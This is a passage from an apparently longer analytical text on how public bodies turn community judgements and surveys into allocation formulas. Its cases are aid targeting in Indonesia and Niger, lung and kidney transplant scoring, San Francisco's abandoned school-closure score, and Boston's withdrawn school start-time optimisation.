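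Follett and Henderson tested the method on data from Burkina Faso and from the first Indonesian trial. The weights implied by communities' choices often differed from those of a proxy means test in size and even in direction. The method also predicted community rankings in new villages with fewer errors than a proxy means test makes when it predicts spending. Residents' choices therefore follow a pattern regular enough for a formula to capture. The lower error rate does not mean that the method is better at finding households with low consumption.

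The method can also estimate and remove the effect of connections to local elites on a household's rank, which is sensible where elites direct aid to themselves. In the Indonesian villages, however, residents ranked connected households as *better off* than their consumption indicated, so the correction could move those households closer to receiving aid. If residents had good reason to think that such families could rely on relatives, the correction would discard a judgement the method was supposed to learn.

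It is not known whether people would accept such a formula. In Indonesia, satisfaction was just as high where most residents had stayed away from the meeting, so Alatas and colleagues suggested that people valued knowing a local process had taken place. People in a village that received a list based on other villages' meetings might not have that assurance. Researchers could test this by adding to a trial a group of villages that used community weights without holding a meeting.

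### How far the results carry over to rich countries

The accuracy results have limited relevance to rich countries, where governments can check most incomes directly against tax and payroll records. Community ranking also depends on people knowing one another. In Niger, the average household was known to 73% of the other households surveyed in its village. Few welfare offices could expect the people they serve to know one another that well. About 30% of the Indonesian trial's sample was in towns, and community ranking was no less accurate there, relative to the formula, than in the rest of the sample. But a neighbourhood of 54 households is far smaller than a city agency's caseload, and discussing claimants' finances in public would probably break privacy rules.

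The results on legitimacy may be more useful, because officials in rich countries also choose a measurable target and hope the public will accept it. In Indonesia, a method that was slightly worse by the official measure caused far fewer complaints. In Niger, people who had missed out preferred the formula. An agency therefore cannot assume that either more participation or more accurate prediction will make its decisions acceptable. It could test a new method by introducing it in randomly chosen districts first and counting complaints and appeals as well as errors.

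## Surveys used to set official weights: organ transplants and school closures

Two American public bodies asked people for the weights in a formula that officials would then apply, a narrower request than in Indonesia and Niger, where villagers chose recipients directly. The national transplant network surveyed people about donor lungs in 2020 and kidneys in 2022, and San Francisco's school district did so in 2024 to decide which schools to close. The lung formula took effect in 2023, but the school district dropped its closure plan within two weeks of announcing it.

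### A score in place of classes

The transplant network calls its new approach *continuous distribution*. It gives each patient a composite score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The old lung rules sorted patients into classes instead.

A *rating scale* turns each characteristic into a number from 0 to 1, and a weight sets how many points a rating of 1 is worth. For lungs, the network chose weights of 25 points for medical urgency, 25 for expected survival after a transplant, 20 for being under 18, 15 for biology that makes a donor hard to find, 10 for the ease of getting the lungs to the patient, and 5 for having donated an organ.

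Suppose two adults, neither of them a past donor, are waiting for the same lungs. Emil is close to the donor's hospital and has ratings of 0.4 for urgency, 0.6 for survival, 0.1 for biology and 0.9 for ease of delivery. He scores 10 + 15 + 1.5 + 9 = 35.5. Farah is farther away and sicker, with ratings of 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, and scores 17.5 + 15 + 4.5 + 5 = 42. Distance can lower a score by at most 10 points, and even with a delivery rating of zero Farah would have 37 points and stay ahead of Emil.

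This kind of cap makes the weights easy to read, but a goal with a large weight can still have little influence. If nearly every adult on a list had a survival rating between 0.6 and 0.7, the 25-point weight could separate them by only 2.5 points. The rating scales therefore matter as much as the weights, but the network did not put them to a vote. According to Alcorn, the lung committee spent 2019 and much of 2020 choosing the characteristics and building scales for them from clinical evidence.

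### From comparisons to weights

The network set the weights using the *analytic hierarchy process*, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. A participant sees two goals at a time, picks the more important one, and rates how much more important it is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method treats each rating as the ratio between the two goals' weights.

A participant called Grace might compare three goals in pairs. She rates urgency 2 against survival and 4 against proximity, and survival 3 against proximity. Her answers fill the upper right of a comparison matrix, and their reciprocals fill the lower left.

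| | Urgency | Survival | Proximity | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | **0.56** |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | **0.32** |
| Proximity | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | **0.12** |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three entries. Dividing each mean by the sum of all three, 3.58, gives the weights. With three goals, this shortcut gives the same weights as Saaty's procedure, which uses the matrix's principal eigenvector.

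Grace's answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is twice as important as survival, and survival three times as important as proximity, urgency should be six times as important as proximity, but she said four. Multiplying each entry in the first row by the weight of its column, adding the results, and dividing by the weight on urgency gives 3.018, where perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3. The *consistency index* is the excess over 3 divided by one less than the number of goals, or 0.018 / 2 = 0.009. The *consistency ratio* is this index divided by the average index for random answers, which is about 0.58 for three goals. Grace's ratio is therefore 0.009 / 0.58, or about 0.016. Saaty suggested accepting ratios up to 0.10.

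If she had rated proximity 2 against urgency and kept her other answers the same, her preferences would be circular and the ratio would jump to 0.63. The same arithmetic would still produce weights of 0.33, 0.38 and 0.29, and anyone who saw only those would think her views were balanced. Averaging answers across people can also make conflicting preferences look balanced. If half the participants rate urgency 5 against survival and the other half rate survival 5 against urgency, the geometric mean of their answers is 1, and the two goals get equal weight.

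The check cannot detect a participant who misunderstands a goal but answers consistently. It also doesn't settle what "more important" means. Urgency may matter far more than distance when choosing between a dying patient and a stable one, but far less when the patients are almost equally sick and one is across the country. Someone who rates the goals in general has to imagine how large these differences are, so two people can give different answers because they imagined different cases.

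### Who answered about lungs and kidneys

The lung exercise ran online from August to the start of October 2020 and drew 196 people. Of these, 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were classed as patients, mostly transplant recipients and their relatives. People still waiting for lungs, who had the most to gain or lose, were at most a small part of the sample. Participants compared six goals in 15 pairs and answered one more question about two kinds of efficiency. They took eight minutes on average, or about 30 seconds per question.

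The organisers had participants weigh "candidate biology" as a single goal, rather than blood type, height and immune sensitivity separately, because clinical data can show how much each of these affects a patient's chance of a match. This was sensible, since few patients could say how much harder it is to match a short person than a sensitised one.

The groups disagreed considerably. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. The old medical score gave urgency two thirds of the weight and survival after transplant one third. All the groups wanted more emphasis on survival, but hospital professionals moved only to 56% urgency and 44% survival, while the general public almost reversed the old balance, at 36% and 64%.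 Opinions also split within groups. Among both patients and hospital professionals, some gave extreme weight to urgency and others to survival, and each group's average fell near the middle.

Because hospital professionals were the largest group, Alcorn also reports an average that counts six groups equally. This average is not clearly fairer, because four of the six groups were professionals and patients' share of the result fell to one sixth, from the 31% they would have had if every participant had counted equally.

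The table compares that average with the committee's own answers to the same exercise and with the weights the network adopted.

| | Participants, groups counted equally | Committee, 2020 | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 18 | 27 | **25** |
| Survival after transplant | 19 | 10 | **25** |
| Under 18 | 22 | 26 | **20** |
| Hard to match biologically | 18 | 10 | **15** |
| Ease of delivery | 10 | 9 | **10** |
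| Past living donor | 11 | 9 | **5** |

The first two columns add up to 98 and 91 as published, so differences of a point or two mean little. The adopted weights are closer to the participants' weights (a total difference of 24 points) than to the committee's (33 points). Participants wanted more weight on biology and on survival than the committee did, and both rose. But neither group had asked for as much as 25 points for survival, so the survey cannot fully explain the adopted weights. The committee also had to follow federal law, which requires balancing several aims, and it planned to simulate different sets of weights before proposing a policy.

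The goal also changed. Participants had judged one-year survival after a transplant, and several wrote that one year was too short. The adopted score uses five-year survival. A survey weight applies to the measure participants judged, so strictly speaking they did not weigh five-year survival, though the change went in the direction commenters had asked for.

The organisers improved the questions for kidneys. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) describes an exercise, run from January 27 to March 23, 2022, in which 431 people compared eight goals in 28 pairs. The organisers described each goal as a type of patient. A patient who could no longer get dialysis represented urgency, and "a very nearby candidate", a short drive from the donor's hospital, represented efficiency. Four days in, they added that participants should assume the other patient was a very long flight away.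 This specified the size of the difference, which participants have to imagine when they are asked only how important a goal is.

Participants ranked urgency first and ease of delivery last, but some pairs were still hard to compare. One participant commented that comparing children with patients expected to live long made little sense, because a child would normally be expected to live longer with a kidney anyway. Another noted that losing all access to dialysis is rare. If so, even a very large weight on urgency would change few decisions, and its top ranking is a weaker guide to how the system would treat most patients than it seems.

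Hospital professionals made up 65% of the kidney sample, patients 10% and the general public 1%. When the groups were weighted equally, one member of the public had roughly 65 times the influence of one hospital professional, and a handful of people determined a sixth of the result. Both of Larkin's averages are therefore fragile, one because it mostly reflects hospital staff and the other because it depends heavily on very few people. Both reports warn the committees that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

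### After the switch

In the first year of the new lung rules, transplants rose and deaths on the waiting list fell, while lungs travelled farther on average. The designers had hoped for this, but the evidence only compares outcomes before and after the change, with no patients left under the old rules. Donor supply and lung preservation technology were also changing at the time.

Patients with type O blood received transplants at a lower rate under the composite score than before. They can take only type O lungs, which patients of every other blood type can also take. The old rules protected them by favouring patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's. The composite score replaced that protection with points for being hard to match, and the lower rate resulted from giving type O patients too few of these points. In September 2023, six months after the switch, the network raised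 their points.

The mistake was in the scale that converted blood type into points, not in the answers of the survey participants, who had weighed biology against the other goals. The network found it because it was counting transplants by blood type, and could correct it because the allocation runs again every time there is a new donor. In 2025, lungs were still the only organ that the network allocated by this kind of composite score. Kidneys, livers and hearts remained under older rules, so the 2022 survey answers about kidneys had not yet been tested in the same way.

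### Twelve coins in San Francisco

In spring 2024, San Francisco's school district, which was losing pupils, set out to rank its schools for closure or merger by a composite score. A higher score made a school less likely to close. The district grouped ten measures under equity, excellence and effective use of resources (SFUSD, 2024). People rated the importance of draft criteria in a first online survey and distributed imaginary coins in a second.

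According to the San Francisco Unified School District's *Composite Score Primer*, people divided 12 coins among the measures within each of three categories, equity, access and excellence, and the survey drew over 9,000 responses. The weights on the categories themselves came from the District Advisory Committee, with guidance from the administration, and were 0.5 for equity and 0.25 for each of the other two. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, instead reported that parents divided the 12 coins between the three categories.

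| Category and weight | Measure | Average coins | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, 0.5 | School access | 5.0 | 20.8% |
| | Programme access | 4.4 | 18.3% |
| | Historical inequities | 2.6 | 10.8% |
| Excellence, 0.25 | Academic performance | 4.8 | 10.0% |
| | Culture and climate | 3.9 | 8.1% |
| | Socio-emotional development | 3.3 | 6.9% |
| Use of resources, 0.25 | Family demand | 3.9 | 8.1% |
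| | Enrolment | 2.9 | 6.0% |
| | Teacher turnover | 2.6 | 5.4% |
| | Building condition | 2.5 | 5.2% |

The last column multiplies the category weight by the share of coins, so school access gets 0.5 × 5.0/12. The public's answers made little difference to the figures in that column. If everyone had spread their coins evenly, eight of the ten would have changed by no more than two percentage points. School access would have had 16.7%, about four points less than it got. Giving equity half the total weight instead of a third raised school access by about seven points, and respondents were not asked about that decision.

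The averages may be close to even because people valued the measures about equally, or because many did not know how to divide the coins. A copyright lawyer with a child in the district told Mission Local that the survey was like a logic puzzle. A volunteer who helped Spanish-speaking parents could get only two of them through it in half an hour, because they kept telling her that all of these things were important. People who can't make sense of the question would naturally split their coins evenly, just as Grace's circular answers produced near-equal weights. The analytic hierarchy process asks for overlapping judgments, which can reveal this confusion, but a single division of coins does not.

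The respondents also differed from the district's families. *Closing Schools Hurts Students and Their Families*, a petition against the closures, cites a Stanford analysis in which 35% of respondents were white, compared with 12% of pupils, and 14% were Latino, compared with 32% of pupils. About 40% of the parents who responded had advanced degrees, and only half of all respondents completed the questions about the measures. The petition is partisan, but its figures fit what Mission Local reported about an online, voluntary survey. If the figures are right, the weights are based on perhaps half of the 9,000 responses.

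The district tried to correct the imbalance by giving more weight to under-represented racial groups. Based on the petition's shares, a Latino response would have a weight of about 2.3 and a white response about one third. But the district did not adjust for income or education. If the Latino parents who answered were mostly graduates with time to spare, the correction gave more weight to the views of Latino graduates and did nothing for the parents the volunteer was helping.

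The district also changed its definition of programme access after the second survey opened. When Philippe Marchand, a statistician with two children in the district's schools, wrote a critique during that survey, the district defined programme access as the percentage of pupils in language, special education or career programmes. In the final score, it also counted pupils from low-income families. A parent who had given four coins to the availability of programmes had, in effect, also helped to protect schools with many poor pupils, which she might well have supported but had not been asked about.

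Marchand calculated that pupils' race and family income alone accounted for 86% of the variation in elementary schools' English results and 84% in mathematics. Test scores were therefore a poor measure of how well a school taught, and a composite score that rewarded them would tend to close schools in poor areas. PPSSF's *Data Talk*, a later article by Marchand for a parents' organisation, says that the district responded to such warnings by changing the equity measures and doubling their influence. The district reported that this worked on average, because a school's poverty rate and its share of Black or Latino pupils no longer predicted its composite score. The advisers and the administration had given equity as much weight as the other two categories combined in order to balance the score, which is a reasonable aim, but their decision makes it hard to call the score the community's own.

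### How 21 points became 65

In October 2024, parents who had studied the published scores reported that, by their calculation, school access contributed 65 of Galileo High School's 91.88 points. They had expected it to contribute at most about 21 points on a scale of 100, because its share of the weight was 20.8%.

Their expectation would have been right for the lung score, where no rating can exceed 1. The district instead *standardised* its measures to put them on a common scale. For each measure, its researchers subtracted the average across all schools and divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely the schools are spread. A school at the average gets 0 and a school one standard deviation above it gets 1, but there is no maximum. A weight of 20.8% is therefore the amount a school gets for each standard deviation, and a school far from the average can get many times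 that amount.

The problem is easiest to see by comparing elementary and high schools. The district measured school access as the average distance to the three nearest schools serving the same ages, adjusted for population density, reasoning that a closure does more harm where the alternatives are far away. High schools are farther apart than elementary schools because there are fewer of them. In a hypothetical district, ignoring the density adjustment, this distance might average 0.8 miles for 91 elementary schools and 2.5 miles for 10 high schools, with a standard deviation of 0.2 miles in each group. Across all 101 schools, the average would be 0.97 miles and the standard deviation 0.55 miles.

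On school access, a typical high school is then 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and a typical elementary school is 0.3 below it. Academic performance has a 10% weight, so the elementary school would have to perform about 6.5 standard deviations better than the high school to make up the difference. Among elementary schools, by contrast, school access counts for too little. A difference of 0.2 miles would be a full standard deviation if the researchers compared elementary schools only with one another, but it now counts as 0.37, so school access has little more than a third of its intended influence on which elementary school closes. Standardising each type of school separately would solve both problems.

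Galileo's figure is thus possible without an arithmetic error, but only in an extreme case. According to SFUSD's *RAI Composite and Metric Scores for All Schools* (2024), the district stretched the final scores to run from about 1 to 100, which suggests a standard deviation of around 20 points. If the ten measures were roughly independent, one standard deviation of school access would be worth about 12 points, and Galileo would have to be more than five standard deviations above the average to gain 65. Its location or the density adjustment might explain that, or there may have been an error. Readers can no longer check this on the district's website, because SFUSD had taken the scores down by October 31, 2024, with a note that they were "not currently pertinent to this work".

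While the scores were still public, Marchand used data from a public records request to recalculate the four measures in the resources category. His results matched the published figures for three of them, which confirms that the district standardised those three across all 101 schools together. But they matched only when he copied what looked like mistakes. For schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade, he had to average the capacity of the elementary part with the capacity of the whole school, which made these schools appear fuller than they were. According to the primer, the building score for a school with two sites would be an average, but the published score used the worse site for two schools and the better site for another. Teacher turnover did not match at all, apparently because the district had used a different pair of years. Marchand remarked that a measure that changes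 so much in one year is a poor way to compare schools.

The enrolment measure also had a scaling problem. The district had told the public that it would measure enrolment as a percentage of capacity, but it used the difference between the two, counted in seats. On that measure, an elementary school with 150 pupils and room for 300 scores better than a high school with 1,800 pupils and room for 2,000, because it has 150 empty seats and the high school has 200. But the elementary school is only 50% full, while the high school is 90% full.

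These errors affected at most a quarter of the total weight, and Marchand cautioned readers not to make too much of them. He objected more to scoring each school on its own. Whether a closure does harm depends on which nearby schools have space and whether they are closing too, and no weighted average of one school's measures includes that information.

### The audit and the halt

On October 8, 2024, the district published a list of 11 schools to close or merge, affecting about 2,000 pupils. An elementary school was eligible only if it had fewer than 260 pupils and a score in the bottom half, so the district did not simply choose the lowest-scoring schools. The survey and the category weights had given enrolment 6% of the score, but the size limit also made it a separate constraint. The limit exempted larger elementary schools however low they scored, and a small school could fall below it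 despite good marks on most measures. Mission Local (2024) reported that the score's designers had deliberately given enrolment a small weight because low enrolment and past neglect often go together.

Three days later, Francis Pearman, the Stanford researcher whose team had calculated the scores, delivered an equity audit. He had simulated 345 closure plans, and the district's plan ranked in the 12th percentile for equity. The closures would have disproportionately affected Black pupils. Most of the listed schools had received less investment than others over the previous 20 years, and the schools due to take in their pupils were lower-performing by the district's measures. Pearman still described the plan's equity as moderate.

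Mission Local obtained the audit and published these findings in a column by Joe Eskenazi, whose children attended a school on the list. He wrote that the district would have done better by throwing darts at school names. His claim holds only if the 345 plans were random. If Pearman had built safeguards for disadvantaged pupils into many of them, the 12th percentile result would still be damaging because it would show that better plans were available, but it would not show that choosing schools at random would have produced one.

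By October 21 the district had cancelled the closures and its superintendent, Matt Wayne, had left. It is unclear how much the audit contributed, since families were already protesting and the school board had earlier delayed the list because of doubts about the method. Before the list came out, Pearman wrote in a statement for SFUSD's *What is the plan?* that the district's approach made it a "potential standard bearer (or cautionary tale)".

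The score may have been better than this history suggests. Chrzan and Pearman (2026), in *A Sandbox for Hard Choices*, simulated 5,040 closure plans for an unnamed large urban district, using the same kinds of measures San Francisco used. Each simulation closed schools one by one in a given order until it reached a target for savings or surplus seats, subject to rules such as a maximum journey to the new school. They compared six ways of ordering the schools with a random order. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, where positive numbers are improvements.

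| Order in which schools were considered | Fair shares across pupil groups | Savings | Surplus seats removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest enrolment first | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.49 |
| Lowest academic performance first | −0.49 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Lowest full composite score first | **0.13** | **0.12** | **0.11** |

The full composite was the only ordering that improved all three results. Without its equity measures, its effect on fair shares dropped to −0.85, the worst of any ordering. Closing the smallest schools first did worse than a random order on every result, including savings, the usual reason for doing it, so the 260-pupil threshold looks like a poor addition to a defensible ranking.

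The composite's gains are small, though, and one of the two researchers had helped to create the score in San Francisco. A direct rule had a much larger effect. When the simulation excluded any closure that would push a disadvantaged group's share of displaced pupils too far above its share of the district, fairness improved by 1.0 standard deviation, but savings fell by 1.4 standard deviations and the number of seats removed fell by 1.5. People can debate that trade-off, but a survey asking them to divide coins between school access and programme access would not have revealed it.

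San Francisco has not returned to the formula. In September 2026, Boehm asked school board candidates whether they would support closures or mergers in 2029–30 (*Meet the school board candidates*, 2026). In October, the board voted 5–2 to guarantee every elementary pupil a place at a neighbourhood school by fall 2028 (Boehm, *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery*, 2026). The plan replaces the assignment system that Robertson and Salehi criticised for ranking options many families disliked. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that parents supported it less than an alternative with more choice. The plan also undermines one of the ten measures, family demand, which was based on the schools parents listed on their applications, because many parents will no longer need to list any. Individual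 closures continue without a district-wide score. In November, officials told families that Junipero Serra Annex, an early education school, would close at the end of the school year, and described the change as a transition (Jiménez and Gutierrez, *SFUSD says Bernal school is 'transitioning.' Parents say it's closing*, 2026).

### Why one formula lasted

The transplant network and the school district made different claims for their survey results. The network told its committee to read the numbers alongside the written comments and then use its own judgement. The district said that its score captured how well a school matched the "stated preferences, values, and priorities" of the community, a claim that a confusing survey with a skewed sample could not support. Representativeness does not explain the different outcomes, since neither sample resembled the people whom the decisions would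 affect. San Francisco also had about 46 times as many responses as the lung exercise.

Clarity helped the network somewhat. Most of its participants worked in transplantation or had been through it, so they could attach some meaning to "post-transplant survival" even in an abstract question. San Francisco's parents had to divide coins between concepts whose definitions were still changing. The kidney exercise shows that both surveys could easily have been improved by describing two concrete cases and stating how far apart they were.

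The scales probably mattered more. Lung ratings run from 0 to 1, so anyone can work out the most a goal can contribute, and a committee that reads "10 points for ease of delivery" knows what it is approving. The district's weights could not be read this way, but parents, and perhaps some officials, took 20.8% to be a maximum and found out otherwise only after the scores came out.

The two cases differ most clearly in whether the weights were to be tested before adoption. The lung committee planned to run simulations after the survey and before setting the policy. In San Francisco, the district presented its criteria and weights to the board in June 2024, before the researchers calculated any scores, and the audit came after the list. Fixing the weights first makes it harder for officials to adjust the formula to save schools they favour, but the district could have hidden the schools' names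 and still examined the pupils displaced and money saved under different weights.

Even a perfect survey might not have saved the closure plan. A patient who would have received lungs under other weights will never know it, whereas families at a listed school know immediately and can organise. The lung formula is also used for thousands of small decisions, so the network could notice the harm to type O patients and repair it within months, while a closed school is hard to reopen. For a decision like a school closure, the most useful question may be about results, as Zilberstein and colleagues recommend. Pearman's simulations show that the district could have presented families with four or five complete plans, including the savings, the journeys and the number of pupils displaced from each group, and asked which they could accept.

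## Case histories: school start times in Boston and San Francisco

Boston and San Francisco both used optimisation to choose new school start times, and officials in each city compared complete timetables before picking one. Boston's superintendent withdrew the new timetable in December 2017, sixteen days after the school committee had unanimously approved the policy behind it. San Francisco began using its timetable in August 2021, three years before its failed plan to close schools. Some of the same researchers worked in both cities. The systems searched for timetables that scored well on a written formula, without using machine learning.

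### How start times affect the number of buses

A school bus usually carries pupils for one school at a time, so a district saves money when the same bus can make several runs in a morning. Suppose three neighbouring schools need 20 bus trips each. If all three start at 8:30, the district needs 60 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same 20 buses can serve all three. If the 8:30 school then moves to 7:30, the district needs 40 buses, even though the other two schools keep their start times.

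Boston was spending over a tenth of its $1 billion school budget on transport. In 1990 it had divided its schools into three tiers, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. It promised to rotate the tiers every five years but never did. By 2017, 74% of high school pupils started before 8:00, which is bad for teenagers' sleep, and a third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00.

That year the district held a public competition for better bus routes, and a team from MIT won. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the team's method. For each school, the program draws up several sets of bus trips, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that buses can move on to another school with little waiting. In tests on invented districts, giving the program two sets per school instead of one reduced the number of buses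 by about 20%, because the cheapest routes for one school can leave its buses in the wrong place for the next.

The routes Boston's staff had planned by hand used 650 buses, and the program's needed only 530. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in autumn 2017, which saved about $5 million a year and kept the average ride at around 23 minutes. None of this required changing school start times.

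### The formula for choosing start times

Choosing start times as well as routes is much harder, because the program cannot work out full bus routes for every possible timetable. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore used a proxy for the cost of buses. It gives a score to each pair of bus trips, based on the gap between the end of one and the start of the other:

score = −(1 − gap / T)

Here T is the longest gap worth considering. If T is 30 minutes, a bus that can start its next trip immediately scores −1, and one with a 15-minute gap scores −0.5. The score is zero if the gap is longer than T or if one bus cannot do both trips. Adding up the scores for all the trips to two schools shows how well their start times fit together, and a lower total means a better fit.

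By itself, this proxy left too few schools with early and late start times, which increased the number of buses. The researchers corrected this by adding a term that favours start times that are far apart.

Other goals enter the formula as penalties for undesirable times. A simplified version of the whole objective is

η₁ × (bus cost) + η₂ × (penalty for early high schools) + η₃ × (penalty for late elementary schools) + …

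where the district chooses each weight η. In its simplest form, the program starts from a random timetable and changes one school's time at a time. It stops when no single change would lower the total, then tries again from other starting points. It cannot guarantee the best timetable, but anyone who wants to improve on its answer has to move at least two schools at once.

With the right start times, Boston could have managed with 450 buses, 15% fewer than the best routes needed under the old timetable. However, few families would choose a school timetable based on how many buses it needs.

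### What Boston asked its families

In December 2016, officials postponed any change so they could analyse the options and consult the public. During that school year, the district asked parents and staff to rate 11 start times between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the school committee, reports replies from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff.

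The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that their favourite time scored 1 and their least favourite 0. They gave parents twice the weight of staff and larger schools more weight than smaller ones. This gave any timetable a preference score, which they plotted against the number of buses. On this trade-off curve, each extra percentage point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars.

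The most popular times were between 8:00 and 8:30, but opinions varied widely even within a school. At one large elementary school where 76 parents replied, each start time on the list had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it. The presentation quoted a parent who suggested taking preferences "largely off the table", and the district mostly did. Officials decided that the average score was not worth optimising, because any time at any school would have both supporters and critics.

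This conclusion was too strong. Parents can disagree about the best time and still agree that some times are terrible. The survey also didn't ask about changing times, so a parent who rated 8:00 above 9:30 had not agreed to rearrange her job and childcare by September. The rescaling hid how strongly parents felt, because a parent's worst time counted as 0 whether she had rated it 5 or 1. The presentation itself included a warning from a teacher at a school that started at 9:30, who wrote "please don't change us!"

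Schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not show whether poorer households wanted different times for their younger children because of their work schedules, a question that turned out to be a large part of the dispute.

The district drew four goals from its meetings and other consultations instead of using individual preferences. It wanted to start more high school pupils after 8:00, send fewer elementary pupils home after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special education pupils, and spend any savings from busing on classrooms. It also wanted to do this equitably. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs and found that Boston could improve the hours of both high schools and elementary schools at little or no cost. They counted only the money spent on buses, not the effort families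 would have to make.

### From the vote to the withdrawal

On December 6, 2017, the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy making these goals the criteria that future start times should optimise. According to NBC Boston, the MIT team was still finalising its models, and the district planned to announce each school's new times the next day.

The timetable was a large improvement by the district's measures. The share of high school pupils starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils dismissed after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. The researchers estimated that it would also free as much as $18 million for classrooms.

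Under Boston's plan, 84% of the city's 125 schools would have new start times, and 17 elementary schools would start at least two hours earlier or later, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Some would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30 and finish in the early afternoon. Parents who work until five would have to pay for more childcare. One YMCA already charged more than $700 a month to look after two children from 3:25 to 6:00.

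More than 80 people signed up to complain at the committee's next meeting, WGBH (2017) reported, and an online petition gathered nearly 9,000 signatures. Some protesters carried signs that read "Families over algorithms". Michelle Wu, then city council president, said no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next, and threatened to vote against the school budget.

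The Boston branch of the NAACP and two other groups also opposed the plan. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, they welcomed later start times for high schools but argued that the other changes would disproportionately burden families of colour. The district replied that, according to its own equity analysis, the changes were spread evenly across racial groups.

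Both sides had figures to support them. The law professor Ellen Goodman gives the district's figures in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Under the new timetable, about 54% of pupils in every major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old one, that was the most common slot only for white pupils, and only 39% of them had it. The civil rights groups counted only elementary pupils, and found that more than two thirds of Black and Latino children and almost 80% of Asian children would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. The two sets of figures are compatible because the new timetable would move high school pupils into the popular 8:00 to 9:00 slot and younger children out of it.

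The groups objected mainly that equal start times do not impose equal burdens. They said that parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, and less able to pay for care when school ended at 1:15 or 1:55. The district had used the share of each group with a popular start time as a proxy for fairness, which did not capture how hard a given time would be for a particular family. The district might have learned this before the vote from a survey with better response rates from poorer schools.

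On December 15 the superintendent, Tommy Chang, said the district would reconsider the schedules, and it held ten public meetings the following week. On December 22 he withdrew the new times. He wrote in a letter that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*).

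The district kept the new bus routes. By 2019, staff were in their third year of running the routing program each summer and adjusting its results by hand during the year, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019). This suggests that Bostonians were not rejecting algorithms in general. The routing program produced a similar kind of saving without requiring families to change their schedules. The City of Boston has since moved almost all its schools to start times of 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so that most buses can make three runs.

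### Why the Boston plan failed

The superintendent's own explanation was that the plan disrupted families too much. The researchers knew how to account for this in the formula. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues list limiting change among the objectives they explored with the district, but it was not one of the four goals.

The form of the penalty would have affected which schedule the program chose. Suppose one option shifts the start time of one school by 120 minutes and another shifts the start times of four equally large schools by 30 minutes each. A penalty on total minutes treats these as equally bad. A penalty on the square of each change gives 14,400 for the first and 3,600 for the second, so it would have steered the program away from the large changes that angered parents most. Wu's one-hour limit would have been a constraint, ruling out those changes altogether.

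Both fixes would have had drawbacks. If high schools leave the earliest slot, either other schools have to take it or the district has to pay for more buses. Goodman argues that more stability would have meant less equity. Nobody seems to have published how much of the benefit to teenagers would have remained under a one-hour limit, so it is uncertain whether the district passed over a less disruptive plan that met most of its goals.

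A second problem was that families learned so late how the plan would affect them. The district reported engaging about 20,000 people, but Citizens for Public Schools (2018), an advocacy group, complained that in 18 months of consultation the district had never shown parents the actual changes. Parents had given general opinions, and general goals are easy to agree with. The group also mentioned an informal survey of about three dozen high school pupils, all of whom opposed the later hours, some because they needed to collect younger siblings or get to jobs. The sample was tiny, but the pupils raised a goal that the formula did not contain. If the district had shown people draft timetables, it would have heard such objections while the researchers could still act on them.

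Earlier disclosure might also have just brought the protests forward. The survey had shown that any timetable would have critics, and people who stand to lose a convenient start time have more reason to attend a meeting than people who stand to gain one. But people mainly objected to what the plan did to young children's schedules, so a different plan could have had a different reception. WGBH reported that parents generally had not objected to later high school start times, which the civil rights groups supported both before and after the district backed down.

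Joi Ito, then at MIT, argues in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that politics defeated a good plan. He had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city, but changed his mind after meeting the researchers. They showed him a photograph in which nearly all the protesting parents were white, although white families made up about 15% of the school population. He thought families who liked the new times had probably paid less attention, and that most people would have accepted the plan if they had understood its goals.

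Ito may be right about the silent beneficiaries. The teachers' union welcomed the withdrawal but said it would disappoint many families who wanted later high school start times. However, a photograph of a protest shows only the people who attended, and parents with inflexible jobs may find it hard to attend. Ito's account also doesn't easily explain why the civil rights groups opposed the plan, since they knew about the goal of later high school start times, agreed with it, and had heard the district's equity argument.

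The missing goal is therefore the main explanation. Late disclosure made the problem worse, because the district discovered its mistake only after announcing a finished timetable. One city's experience is not enough to show how much each factor contributed.

### San Francisco's interactive tool

In December 2020, San Francisco's chief of operations asked Arthur Delarue, one of the MIT researchers, for help with the same problem. From July 2022, a new state law would require high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. The city's schools started at 19 different times, which made it difficult to share buses.

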